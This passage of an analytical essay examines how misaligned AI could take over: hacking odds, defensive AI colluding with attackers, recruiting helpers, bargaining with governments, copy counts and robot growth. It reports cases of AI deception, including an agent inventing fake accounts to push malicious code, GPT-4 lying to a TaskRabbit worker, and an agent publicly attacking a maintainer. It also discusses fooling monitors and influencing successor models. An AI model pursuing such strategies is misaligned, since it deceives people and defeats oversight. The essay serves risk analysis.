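Suppose each attempt to break in has a 30 percent chance of working, and each failed attempt has a 10 percent chance of getting the attacker caught and shut out. An attacker who keeps trying gets in 81 percent of the time. Better defensive AI would lower the first chance and raise the second. If they were 3 percent and 50 percent, the attacker would succeed only 6 percent of the time. A thief can accept those odds, because there are thousands of other companies to try. An AI that needs control of a particular army's weapons has far fewer targets.

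Hugging Face used AI in its defence. According to Uncharted Territories' *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, the company said this let it do in hours what would usually take days. But the restrictions meant to stop people from using leading commercial models for attacks also hindered the defenders. Developers could solve that problem by loosening the restrictions for trusted defenders.

AI attackers may outnumber human defenders. The professional body ISC2 estimated in 2024 that about 5.5 million people worked in cybersecurity. A hundred million expert-level AI copies would outnumber them by about 18 to 1, so human defenders would have to rely on AI systems of their own. Cold Takes raises the possibility that those systems would coordinate with the attackers.

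Shulman gave the same reply when Patel asked whether AI might help people verify each other's intentions. In his scenario, hostile AI systems had already subverted all the others, so defensive AI would report that everything was fine or secretly leave a way in. The investigation at OpenAI is a small example of this difficulty. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to delegate most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have detected any.

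Shulman's reply works if the defenders' AI is already compromised, but it doesn't explain how that happened. Either the first hostile systems got past defenders whose tools still worked, or the defenders' systems independently had the same goal. The premise that all AI systems cooperate amounts to assuming the second. Without that premise, defenders could still use other companies' models, older models and ordinary security software.

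Defenders can also disconnect machines, which doesn't depend on trusting any AI. In 2017, a Russian cyberattack called NotPetya crippled the shipping company Maersk, and its staff rebuilt about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in around ten days. But disconnection is disruptive, and becomes more so as AI systems take over more of the work. A hospital or power company that relied on them might not be able to function without them. People also won't disconnect a system they think is working properly, so Shulman's patient AI would try to give them no reason to.

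Computers with no internet connection are harder to reach, but people have broken into them. The malicious program Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, infected such computers at an Iranian nuclear plant and damaged about a thousand centrifuges. Someone probably carried it in on a portable drive, perhaps unknowingly. An AI with no body would also have to find someone to do this, and persuade, pay or deceive them.

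## Persuasion, bargaining and human helpers

Someone who carries a portable drive into a guarded building for an AI is a human helper, even if they don't know whom they are working for. In Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story, the AI needs a helper to mix the vials, and a pathogen project needs a whole staff. An AI could pay such people under a false identity, persuade them, threaten them or openly offer them a bargain. These means are conventional, since spies, swindlers and diplomats have used them for centuries.

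### What the AI must know and deliver

The easiest way for an AI to get human help is to hire people under a false identity. It must know what the job normally pays and how a real employer would sound, and it must pay them, but it does not have to explain the purpose. In 2017, two women wiped a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards. Both said they had thought they were filming a prank. Malaysian prosecutors dropped the murder charge against one and let the other plead guilty to a lesser offence. But the men who recruited the women had met them in person, which an AI could not do without another helper.

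An AI that persuades people to help doesn't have to pay them, but it must know what they already believe and want. It must also keep supplying arguments or company for as long as it needs their help.

To threaten someone, the AI needs damaging information or a way to do harm. It must also convince the victim that it will hold back if they comply, since someone who expects to suffer either way has no reason to obey. Tom's Hardware reported that an AI agent put crude pressure on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the plotting software Matplotlib. After he rejected the agent's code, it published an article accusing him of acting out of ego and fear of competition. It later backtracked. This was retaliation, not a threat, but other volunteers might remember it when they next turn an agent down.

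In an open bargain, the AI admits what it is. It must know what the other side badly wants and can't get elsewhere, have something to hand over, and make its promises believable even though no court would enforce them.

### Debate champions and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with skilled human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes and then rated it again. They weren't told whether the persuader was human.

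The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, received pay for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them talk to the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but their results did not improve significantly.

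The AI lost its whole advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited its replies to roughly human length and speed. Normally it replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. So the AI seems to win by producing more claims than a person can, which is a real advantage but far short of being able to persuade anyone of anything.

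In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, 18 professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had collected more than £800,000 for the same charity, though canvassers usually talk to people instead of typing.

Most of the effect wore off. When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants in the donation experiment got a new bonus after about four and a half months, and the earlier conversation made no detectable difference to how much they donated. Repeated conversations might have longer-lasting effects, but the study did not test this.

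### From a signature to a conspiracy

Giving away 21 pence of a bonus is very different from committing a crime for a stranger. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to sign a real petition with their name and email address, a slightly more demanding act than giving away the money. In the larger of their two experiments, a short conversation with an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign.

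The instructions that made the AI best at changing opinions did not make it best at collecting signatures. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause, while most of the changes of opinion came from people who did not. An AI that wanted people to act would therefore do better to look for sympathisers than to try to convert opponents.

Signing a petition takes a few minutes and carries hardly any risk, whereas a conspirator must risk prison, follow instructions for months and keep quiet. Unlike participants in a persuasion study, potential conspirators are also not paid by a researcher to read the recruiter's messages.

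These studies measured averages, though, and a recruiter needs only a few unusual people. Suppose one person in 10,000 would do something seriously illegal for an AI, and one in 500 would report the approach. An AI that approached people at random would have to try 100,000 to find ten helpers, and about 200 of those people would report it. An AI that already chats with hundreds of millions of users could do much better, because it could get to know them first and approach only the most promising.

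The online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could take over with persuasive skill only slightly above human level. Lenin and Hitler took power with human powers of persuasion. The essay concedes that most people with such ambitions fail, but an AI could back many of them and put more effort into those who make progress. It also points to chatbot users who have wrecked their lives under an AI's influence, although people in that state would probably make unreliable conspirators.

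One commenter doubted that AI would soon exceed people at persuasion, because evolution has shaped the human mind for persuasion far more than for mathematics. The debate experiments are evidence against this view, at least for text conversations. Another commenter imagined a likeable but not especially intelligent AI that acts as a go-between for a few talented people who would not otherwise trust one another. This requires less of the AI than turning an opponent into a fanatic.

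### Fake accounts and a hired worker

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to trick a software developer into helping it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models, giving the agents open internet access and switching off the filters that normally block cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

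In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source software project, whose code anyone can inspect. It researched the people in charge and, without being told to deceive anyone, invented identities to press one of them to accept the code.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) names the project as myNetwork. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, posted a warning that the code was malicious. The agent altered the code, claimed the harmful part was left over from private testing, and used a second fake account to back up the first. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, quotes one of its replies: "I don't think your warning is fair."

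Demir began to doubt himself. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, checked it with Anthropic's Claude and found he had been right. The maintainer refused the code. Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," he told Reuters, in an interview carried in NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*.

The agent was persistent, but one developer and a student were enough to stop it. It also wrongly believed that infecting the project would get it into its target in the exercise. AISI could not establish how far the agent knew it was dealing with real people, and warned that in several cases it had come close to succeeding. The public setting probably helped the defenders, because Demir could see what the agent was telling the maintainer. Someone who gets a private message has no bystander to warn them, although the agent's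 private emails to two developers apparently failed too.

Hiring someone is easier than fooling a suspicious developer. In 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, testers had the model ask a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher operated the website for the model, so the test is evidence that GPT-4 could lie plausibly to a worker, but not that it could manage staff by itself.

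### What an AI could offer a government

Hired strangers can run errands, but they can't provide territory where police won't raid the server farm. In his interview with Patel, Shulman suggests that hostile AI systems could get such territory by approaching states that lag behind in AI. If the United States and its allies were ahead, these might include North Korea, Russia or China. The state would supply workers and infrastructure for robots or server farms under the AI systems' control, and in return it would get technology that let it catch up. A government that refused would have to worry that another would accept.

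Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies, though he thought the AI might pose as a criminal gang that needed servers. Shulman replied that the AI would have plenty of arguments, such as that it wasn't hostile to humanity and that treating its partners well afterwards would require little of it.

Shulman admits that neither side could easily trust the other. The government could take the technology and seize the servers, and the AI could break its word once it had its robots. They could trade in small instalments, starting with something the government can check immediately, such as a working piece of software. But instalments give each side a reason to keep its word only while it still expects more from the other. The AI's promises are least reliable at the end, when it no longer needs the workers, and a careful government would stop before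 then, though a desperate one might not.

Open offers also expose the AI. If each government it approaches has a 5 percent chance of accepting, and each one that refuses has a 50 percent chance of warning the world, the AI has only about a 10 percent chance of finding a partner before a warning goes out. It could survive the warning if it already had a strong deterrent, such as a pathogen.

In Shulman's scenario, the AI would combine the offer with threats to individual leaders. An AI that knew where a president was and could arrange an assassination could tell him that he would die that day unless he cooperated. But he could tell his bodyguards about the threat, and if he seemed to be taking orders from an AI, his officials might stop obeying him.

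Deceiving leaders might work better than threatening them. Patel's example is Lyndon Johnson, who convinced segregationist politicians that he was their ally and then, as president, did more than almost anyone to defeat their cause. The deception took him decades, and he did much of it face to face.

An AI that makes its allies stronger needs fewer of them. Shulman recalls a casualty ratio of about 100 to 1 in the opening battles of America's wars with Iraq, and attributes much of it to better-aimed weapons. He thinks AI could improve targeting further and perhaps find the submarines that carry part of a country's nuclear arsenal. Better targeting extends what armies already do, but reliably tracking those submarines would require an invention, since no country is publicly known to be able to do it.

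Patel objected that the Taliban and the Vietcong had outlasted a far better-equipped American army. Shulman answered that the Americans could destroy any fixed position but, within their legal and ethical limits, could not suppress resistance person by person. He said an AI that controlled a territory could watch everyone there through their phones, but conceded that it would first need military dominance and the government's surrender.

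### Cortés and his allies

Shulman's main precedent is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, in which local people did most of the fighting. According to *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020), Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men. For the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, so the Spaniards made up roughly one percent of his army.

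Kokotajlo also cites Francisco Pizarro, who captured the Inca emperor with 168 soldiers, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European troops. Afonso's enemies sometimes had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can conquer large parts of the world with somewhat better technology, strategy and diplomacy. An AI might therefore need no new physical technology. He suggests that AI systems advising the winning side in a human war could end up as its real rulers.

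Readers objected that disease accounted for much of the conquistadors' success, and Kokotajlo limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption. He dropped that limit after reading three long history books, and stood by his opinion in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*.

Historians emphasize both disease and native allies in explaining the Spanish conquest. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), counts epidemics, divisions between native peoples and steel weapons among the main causes. Ross Hassig, in *Mexico and the Spanish Conquest* (1994), stresses that native states such as Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, joined the war for reasons of their own.

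Tlaxcala joined Cortés in 1519, before smallpox reached central Mexico, so the alliance did not depend on the disease. In mid-1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the Aztec capital, inflicting heavy losses, and Tlaxcala took in the survivors. Smallpox then spread through the region and killed the new Aztec emperor before the siege began. Without allies, Cortés would almost certainly have died in 1520. It is much less clear whether he could have won in 1521 without smallpox.

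Pizarro also arrived after an epidemic and during a civil war. Afonso had neither advantage, but he set out only to take ports, and he failed to capture Aden, one of the most important. Afonso's case is therefore the best answer to the objection about disease, but his conquest was also the least ambitious.

Kokotajlo also says that the conquistadors had few failures to weigh against their successes, though some of the failures were bad. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés defeated in 1520, later led about 300 men into Florida, and only four survived.

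The Spanish conquest of Mexico is good evidence that an outsider can win by joining an existing quarrel. It is weaker evidence that an outsider can control a state through its leader, because Cortés took the emperor Moctezuma hostage in November 1519 and Tenochtitlan had revolted anyway by the following summer. The Tlaxcalans, who allied with Cortés, had no way of knowing what Spanish rule would be like, while governments today have had years of warnings about AI takeover. But a government losing a war might still accept dangerous help.

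### Helpers who talk

Shulman treats persuasion and propaganda as one tool among several that might tip the balance. He doesn't think it is a "magic weapon", and says people put up a lot of resistance to it. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* disputes a friend's more skeptical view that people, unlike software, notice strange events and push back, as Demir did.

titotal's objection is that large conspiracies leak. The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to measure this in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). From three conspiracies that came to light, he estimated that each member had a chance of about four in a million per year of exposing the secret. At that rate, 1,000 helpers would have less than a one percent chance of exposing an AI's plan within two years, while 50,000 would have about a one in three chance.

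Grimes deliberately chose assumptions that favoured the conspirators, and his cases involved American government programmes whose staff had careers to protect. Criminals an AI hired online would probably be much less discreet. If each had a one percent chance per year of giving the plan away, 100 of them would have only about a 13 percent chance of keeping it secret for two years.

If helpers don't know they are working for an AI, each can reveal only one errand and a false employer. But helpers who don't know the work is secret have no reason to keep quiet about it, and they may talk about a strange job or post pictures of it. Someone also has to coordinate the errands. If the AI does this itself, no human knows the whole plan, but investigators can still trace the payments and messages.

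Recent Russian sabotage in Europe is a fair guide to what remote recruitment can achieve. In March 2024, men recruited through the messaging app Telegram set fire to a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. The fire did real damage, but the police caught the group, and a judge sentenced the organiser to 17 years in prison. A foreign intelligence service loses little when helpers like these are caught, and so would an AI. Plans that need the same skilled people for years, such as running a secret laboratory, are far more vulnerable to such losses.

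### How much skill and access this takes

An expert-level AI could hire strangers for errands. Winning territory from a government probably requires an AI at least as good as the best human negotiators. Shulman imagines one that is better still and has stolen information about everyone it deals with. None of this needs new science, so it requires no speed-up in research. A large AI population would help, because a separate copy could give each helper its full attention, which no human spymaster can do.

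The AI would also need wide access to people, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that platforms can restrict this by checking who their users are. In AISI's exercise, GitHub suspended one of the accounts the agent had created. An AI that people already consult every day would have that access until its developer noticed what it was telling them. An AI working through hired helpers would also need a steady income, since paying a thousand people $50,000 each would cost $50 million a year.

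## Money, AI population and a place in the economy

An AI that needs $50 million a year to pay its helpers could steal or earn the money. In 2022 Karnofsky argued on Cold Takes that expert-level AI systems could earn far more than that because there would be so many of them. He thinks they could defeat humanity without being cleverer than skilled people. He compares them to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

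### Several hundred million copies

Training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky compares this to Windows, which cost Microsoft a lot to develop but costs very little to run on one computer. A company that has just trained the first expert-level system therefore already has enough chips to run a great many copies of it.

His figures come from Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report of 2020, which estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, partly by comparing AI systems with the human brain. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing used for training could then run copies for a total of

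10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 320 million years. That is enough for 320 million copies to run for a year each. The world has about 5 billion people of working age, so he puts the AI population at 5 to 10 percent of that number. It would outnumber the American armed forces, reserves included, by more than 100 to 1.

The number of copies depends entirely on the ratio of training cost to running cost. Karnofsky's running cost is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate because he chose his figures to fit an early arrival, around 2036. He notes that her central assumptions would give more copies despite the higher running cost, so they must also make training more expensive.

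| Operations to train | Operations per second to run one copy | Copies for a year | Share of working-age people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 320 million | 6% |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million | 0.6% |
| 10³¹ | 10¹⁵ | 320 million | 6% |

If the running cost alone rises tenfold, the AI population falls to 32 million. That is no longer close to the number of humans, but it is still more than any company or army employs. Copies can also work all 168 hours of the week, so together they would work as many hours as about 130 million people with 40-hour jobs.

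Some existing language models have a much lower ratio of training computing to running computing. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or word fragment, of text, and running takes about two. The computing used to train a model can therefore produce only about three tokens of output per token of training text. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The same amount of computing could run about 150,000 copies for a year, each writing ten tokens a second.

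To get Karnofsky's population at that writing speed, a developer would have to train the system on about 2,000 times as much text as Llama, or give it an equivalent amount of practice by trial and error. Developers have been adding such practice, which raises the ratio. They can also run copies on chips they didn't use for training. These factors make several hundred million copies possible, but that number doesn't follow just because training takes more computing power than running.

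### Earning money and renting more chips

Karnofsky treats the first few hundred million copies as a starting point. They could earn money to rent more hardware and could also look for ways to run more copies on the same chips. He thinks this could quickly lead to billions of copies and a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.

An AI copy could earn more than it costs to rent the computing power it runs on. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice, enough to run four of Karnofsky's copies. Renting an H100 cost around two dollars an hour in 2025, or 50 cents per copy. A copy that earned $25 an hour as a programmer could pay for itself and 49 others. If running costs were ten times higher, it could still pay for itself and four others.

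However, any company could do the same. If companies already run hundreds of millions of expert-level copies, competition will push the price of the copies' work down towards the cost of running them, so an AI working for itself would have little left to save after paying its running costs.

Karnofsky also considers a world where people deliberately limit expert-level AI to a tiny part of the available computing power. He borrows Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A single AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some human allies and grow with hardly any competition. To outsiders, it might look like a group of people renting servers to trade on financial markets.

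World output is about $110 trillion a year. To match it, 320 million AI copies would have to produce about $340,000 each, or two billion copies $55,000 each. But most of the income would belong to the companies that ran the copies. The AI systems could spend only what they diverted or what human allies earned for them.

Financial trading, one of Karnofsky's main suggestions, requires few staff, but an AI that did as well as Jane Street would still be poor compared with a large country. Jane Street is among the most successful trading firms, and its trading revenue in 2024 was about $20 billion. Tens of billions of dollars would not build a nation-scale military, as Shulman told Patel when discussing stolen money. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024, so $50 billion would have covered about a week of that spending. A private buyer with that much money would also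 struggle to find a willing seller of fighter aircraft.

### A protected base

To equip an army, AI systems would therefore have to make much of the equipment themselves, which is one purpose of the headquarters Karnofsky describes. They could spread across several such sites, and a government might defend a site in exchange for their help.

Cold Takes suggests that a huge AI population could live in a relatively small space, perhaps underground. The space seems plausible, but the electricity use would be hard to hide. At four copies to a chip, a million copies would need 250,000 chips. If these were H100s, they and their cooling and other equipment would draw about 350 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces. Newer chips would need less. A base with 10,000 copies would need only about 3.5 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use, but that would be too few copies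 to outnumber human opponents.

From the base, Karnofsky's AI systems could build overwhelming amounts of military equipment. They could also infiltrate computers around the world until they could disable or control most other people's equipment, develop extremely powerful weapons such as bioweapons, or combine these approaches. His account doesn't require superintelligence, but it does include some invention. If the AI systems rely on a new pathogen, they face the same laboratory delays as any other pathogen project. Building ordinary weapons avoids the research but takes factories, raw materials and time.

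AI systems elsewhere could help the base by refusing to work for anyone else. People could shut down the ones they caught, but would then lose the use of their own servers and robots while the base went on growing. Karnofsky also imagines people making robots for the AI systems without knowing that the robots contain a hidden means of control.

Governments would probably see some warning signs first. Karnofsky expects occasional incidents in which AI systems get caught lying, stealing or exploiting security flaws, much as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. He doubts these would be enough to prevent a takeover. Civil wars and revolutions have warning signs too, but people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together.

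### When people hand over control

AI systems would have less need for a secret base if people had already put them in charge of the factories and weapons. In Shulman's patient scenario, people build the automated army themselves because countries distrust each other.

A country that is a year or two ahead in AI can put off building robot armies that might overthrow its own government, but only until its rivals catch up. Shulman argues that industry and military power could grow so quickly that a country left out of the expansion would be helpless against one that had gone through it. Even if governments built no formal robot army, AI systems would be running the robot factories. Shulman also points out that every major power has an interest in not being overthrown by AI, so credible agreements between them could remove much of this pressure.

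Paul Christiano describes a slower handover in *What failure looks like* (2019). AI systems become very good at achieving measurable goals, such as company profits or low crime figures, and people let them make more decisions because the measured results are good. But a police force can also lower reported crime by suppressing complaints, and a company can raise profits by manipulating customers. At first people notice such problems and correct the measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated to correct, and people lose the ability to steer society, perhaps without ever reaching a point where everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

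Christiano's second concern is that training might also produce AI systems that want power, which the first concern does not require. This might happen because behaving well is a good strategy for gaining influence. Such systems would begin by making money for their owners and giving sensible advice, so that more people consulted them. They would stop cooperating once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at the same time. He thinks this would probably happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. It could also happen without violence, if generals found that their automated forces ignored an order and that their means of responding failed in the same way.

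*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control permanently even if AI systems never coordinated to take it. Economies and governments now serve people fairly well partly because they need human workers. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it. If AI systems did most of the work, people would have less income to spend and less to gain by going on strike. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

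Companies that insisted on human supervision would lose business to those that didn't. People would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make companies need AI more. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people remain rich but make few of the important economic decisions. In a worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford basic necessities.

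This outcome would be a takeover only if AI systems ended up with lasting control that people didn't want them to have. If a few owners of AI companies still gave the orders, it would be a human seizure of power. But AI systems that did want a takeover would benefit from the same commercial pressures and would have to do much less in secret.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. The criticism has some merit, because people who had lost their jobs could still vote, protest and block construction sites. Christiano expects some countries to really slow down, but thinks they would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. They would not fall behind in this way if the leading countries slowed down together.

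Patel uses the British East India Company as his example of a business that became a ruler. Founded in 1600, it allied with some Indian rulers against others, and by 1803 it had an army of nearly 200,000, most of them Indian. The company shows that a commercial foothold can turn into political control. But it took more than 150 years to win its first large territory, and it had its own soldiers and the backing of the British state.

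### Thirty thousand agents and a few shops

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*. Karnofsky's population would be about 10,000 times as large, which would take a little over 13 doublings to reach. The count excludes agents that Anthropic's customers run, so it understates the total population. But these agents are not yet independent expert workers, since Anthropic found no area of its research in which Claude worked fully autonomously, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports.

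Software already does most of the monitoring. One system checks each action before an agent carries it out. In August it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system examines records afterwards, flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and passes about 50 of the most serious cases to people each week. With thousands of times as many agents, people would have to rely even more on automated monitors, which could themselves be among the AI systems cooperating in a takeover.

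The agents are also helping to build better agents. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought AI assistance accounted for much of the speedup, although one of Anthropic's founders said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

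AI systems have done less well at running businesses. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), models managed a simulated vending machine, and even the best ones sometimes sold nothing. Anthropic then let a version of Claude run a small, real shop in its San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because employees persuaded Claude to sell them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and Anthropic concluded that it would not have hired Claude for the job.

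The results improved with newer models, better software and a rule that the AI must check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with losses largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. But the AI still had to check with a person before buying anything, and people stocked the shelves and rescued it from bad deals. It nearly agreed to an onion contract that would have broken a 1958 American law.

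Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI boss to impose discipline. The boss approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. It had many of the same blind spots as the shopkeeper because both used the same model. Karnofsky's headcount does not account for this problem. Copies of one model might all miss the same thing, whereas several hundred million people would make different mistakes and could correct one another.

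Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, has since put AI agents in charge of whole shops and cafés. Fortune (2026) reports that when one café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers. For a shop in San Francisco, the company gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna hired staff but made mistakes with their schedules and placed large orders the shop didn't need, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

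An AI could earn money by writing software or doing other remote work instead of running a shop, so the shops are weak evidence about how much AI systems could earn. They are better evidence that an AI can already recruit and manage people for physical work, although a human company backed the AI in these cases and it had no need to hide.

### The time this takes

Expert-level skill would be enough for most of these steps if the AI systems could work for long periods without anyone correcting them. How many copies they need depends on the goal. A thousand copies that each cleared $50,000 a year could pay for a thousand human helpers. Rivalling humanity's workforce would take hundreds of millions of copies, and no AI could run that many until people had built the data centres.

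If AI systems use existing kinds of weapons, they don't need to speed up research. They instead need years of deployment, during which companies learn to rely on them and governments automate their forces. The number of years depends partly on how fast the number of robots can grow.

The wait makes replacement by a newer model a more serious risk. Companies often replace their models within a year, so an AI that expected to benefit from a takeover in ten years would need its successors to share its aims. It could try to influence their training and risk getting caught, or rely on them to develop the same aims on their own. Models from rival companies would also have to cooperate for the whole period, even though each company could gain customers by exposing a competitor's AI. If an AI acted early to avoid these risks, its power stations and chip factories would still depend on human workers.

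## Doing without human workers

An AI that depended on human workers would soon shut down if they died or walked out, so it would destroy itself by killing them too early. Fuel deliveries would stop, nobody would repair faults on the grid, and data centres would lose power once their backup generators ran out of diesel.

To avoid this, it would have to become self-sufficient. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes how much work that involves. The AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace everything that wears out, just to keep running. They could make more copies of themselves for a while by improving their software, but after that they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power supplies. Over longer periods they would also have to replace materials that ran out and survive rare disasters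 such as geomagnetic storms.

In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that no major sector can yet produce anything without people. A combine harvester multiplies what a farmer can do, but it does nothing without people. In her debate with Lee, she guessed that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, and he agreed.

### Why building robots might invite attack

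An AI could replace its human workers with robots, but people might notice and try to stop it. The LessWrong post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* starts from this problem. Governments could attack a robot industry before it was complete, while the AI still depended on a few data centres. Nanotechnology seems to solve the problem because the machines could multiply unseen. But many people doubt that nanotechnology or superintelligence will arrive, and doubt even more that both will, so the post considers a world in which neither is possible.

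In that world, an AI secretly takes control of one country and rules it through human puppets. It then builds a robot industry there, mostly underground, with humanoid robots operating machines designed for people. Once this industry can run without human workers, the AI attacks the rest of the world with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and swarms of drones.

The AI's first step, secretly taking over a country, is conventional, since people have staged coups and ruled through puppets before. Building the robot industry is much harder. According to the post, it would have to grow to roughly the size of the whole world economy, which might take about a year. A country with one percent of world output would have to double its output between six and seven times, or once every eight weeks. A country with a quarter of world output would need only two doublings, but would be far harder to take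 over secretly. The post acknowledges that the AI's country would be most vulnerable during this period, and that rival AIs might use the time to take over other countries.

The danger of an attack on robot factories depends on who people think controls the robots. Governments already tolerate robot arms in car factories, and many would welcome a robot industry that made them richer. Only an AI that had already revealed its hostility would need a deterrent to protect its factories.

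### From a million robots to a billion

A billion robots would be about one for every five people of working age. Growing from a million to a billion takes about ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That would take ten years at one doubling a year, or two and a half years at one every three months.

Robots also wear out, though. Suppose the robots build new ones fast enough to double their number in a year if none of them ever failed. This means each robot makes 0.69 new robots a year on average. If a robot lasts L years on average, the doubling time in years is

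0.69 / (0.69 − 1/L).

| Average life of a robot | Doubling time | From a million to a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1 year | 10 years |
| 5 years | 1.4 years | 14 years |
| 2 years | 3.6 years | 36 years |
| 1 year | None, because the number falls | Never |

At this rate of production, a robot has to last about 17 months for the population to grow at all. This is one reason Lee emphasizes reliability so much in his debate with Cotra. His example is a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn down. Robots could last longer if other robots repaired them, but that would still require making spare parts.

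### Estimates for a whole economy

The number of robots can double every year only if mines, steelworks and power stations expand fast enough to supply them. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates that fully automated factories using today's physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar figure in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) and explains the calculation in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

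He uses government tables that show what each of 398 American industries buys from the others. If people consume nothing, the economy has to satisfy

x = Ax + Rx + gKx,

where x is a list of every industry's output. Ax is the goods that industries use up in production, such as the steel in a car. Rx is the equipment they need to replace what wears out. K is the equipment each industry needs per unit of output, so gKx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. Binder looks for the mix of industries that allows the largest g.

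With free labour and machinery used as it is today, Binder gets a growth rate of 0.61 a year, a doubling time of 1.1 years. Running factories around the clock speeds up growth, while paying for robots and computing, poorer ore deposits, replacing fossil fuels and construction delays slow it down. With all of these included, the economy doubles in about 1.2 years, or 2.2 years if people consume part of the output. In a later instalment of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he considers cheaper equipment and other changes in production methods, and his central estimate of the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. Ten doublings would then take between three and seven years.

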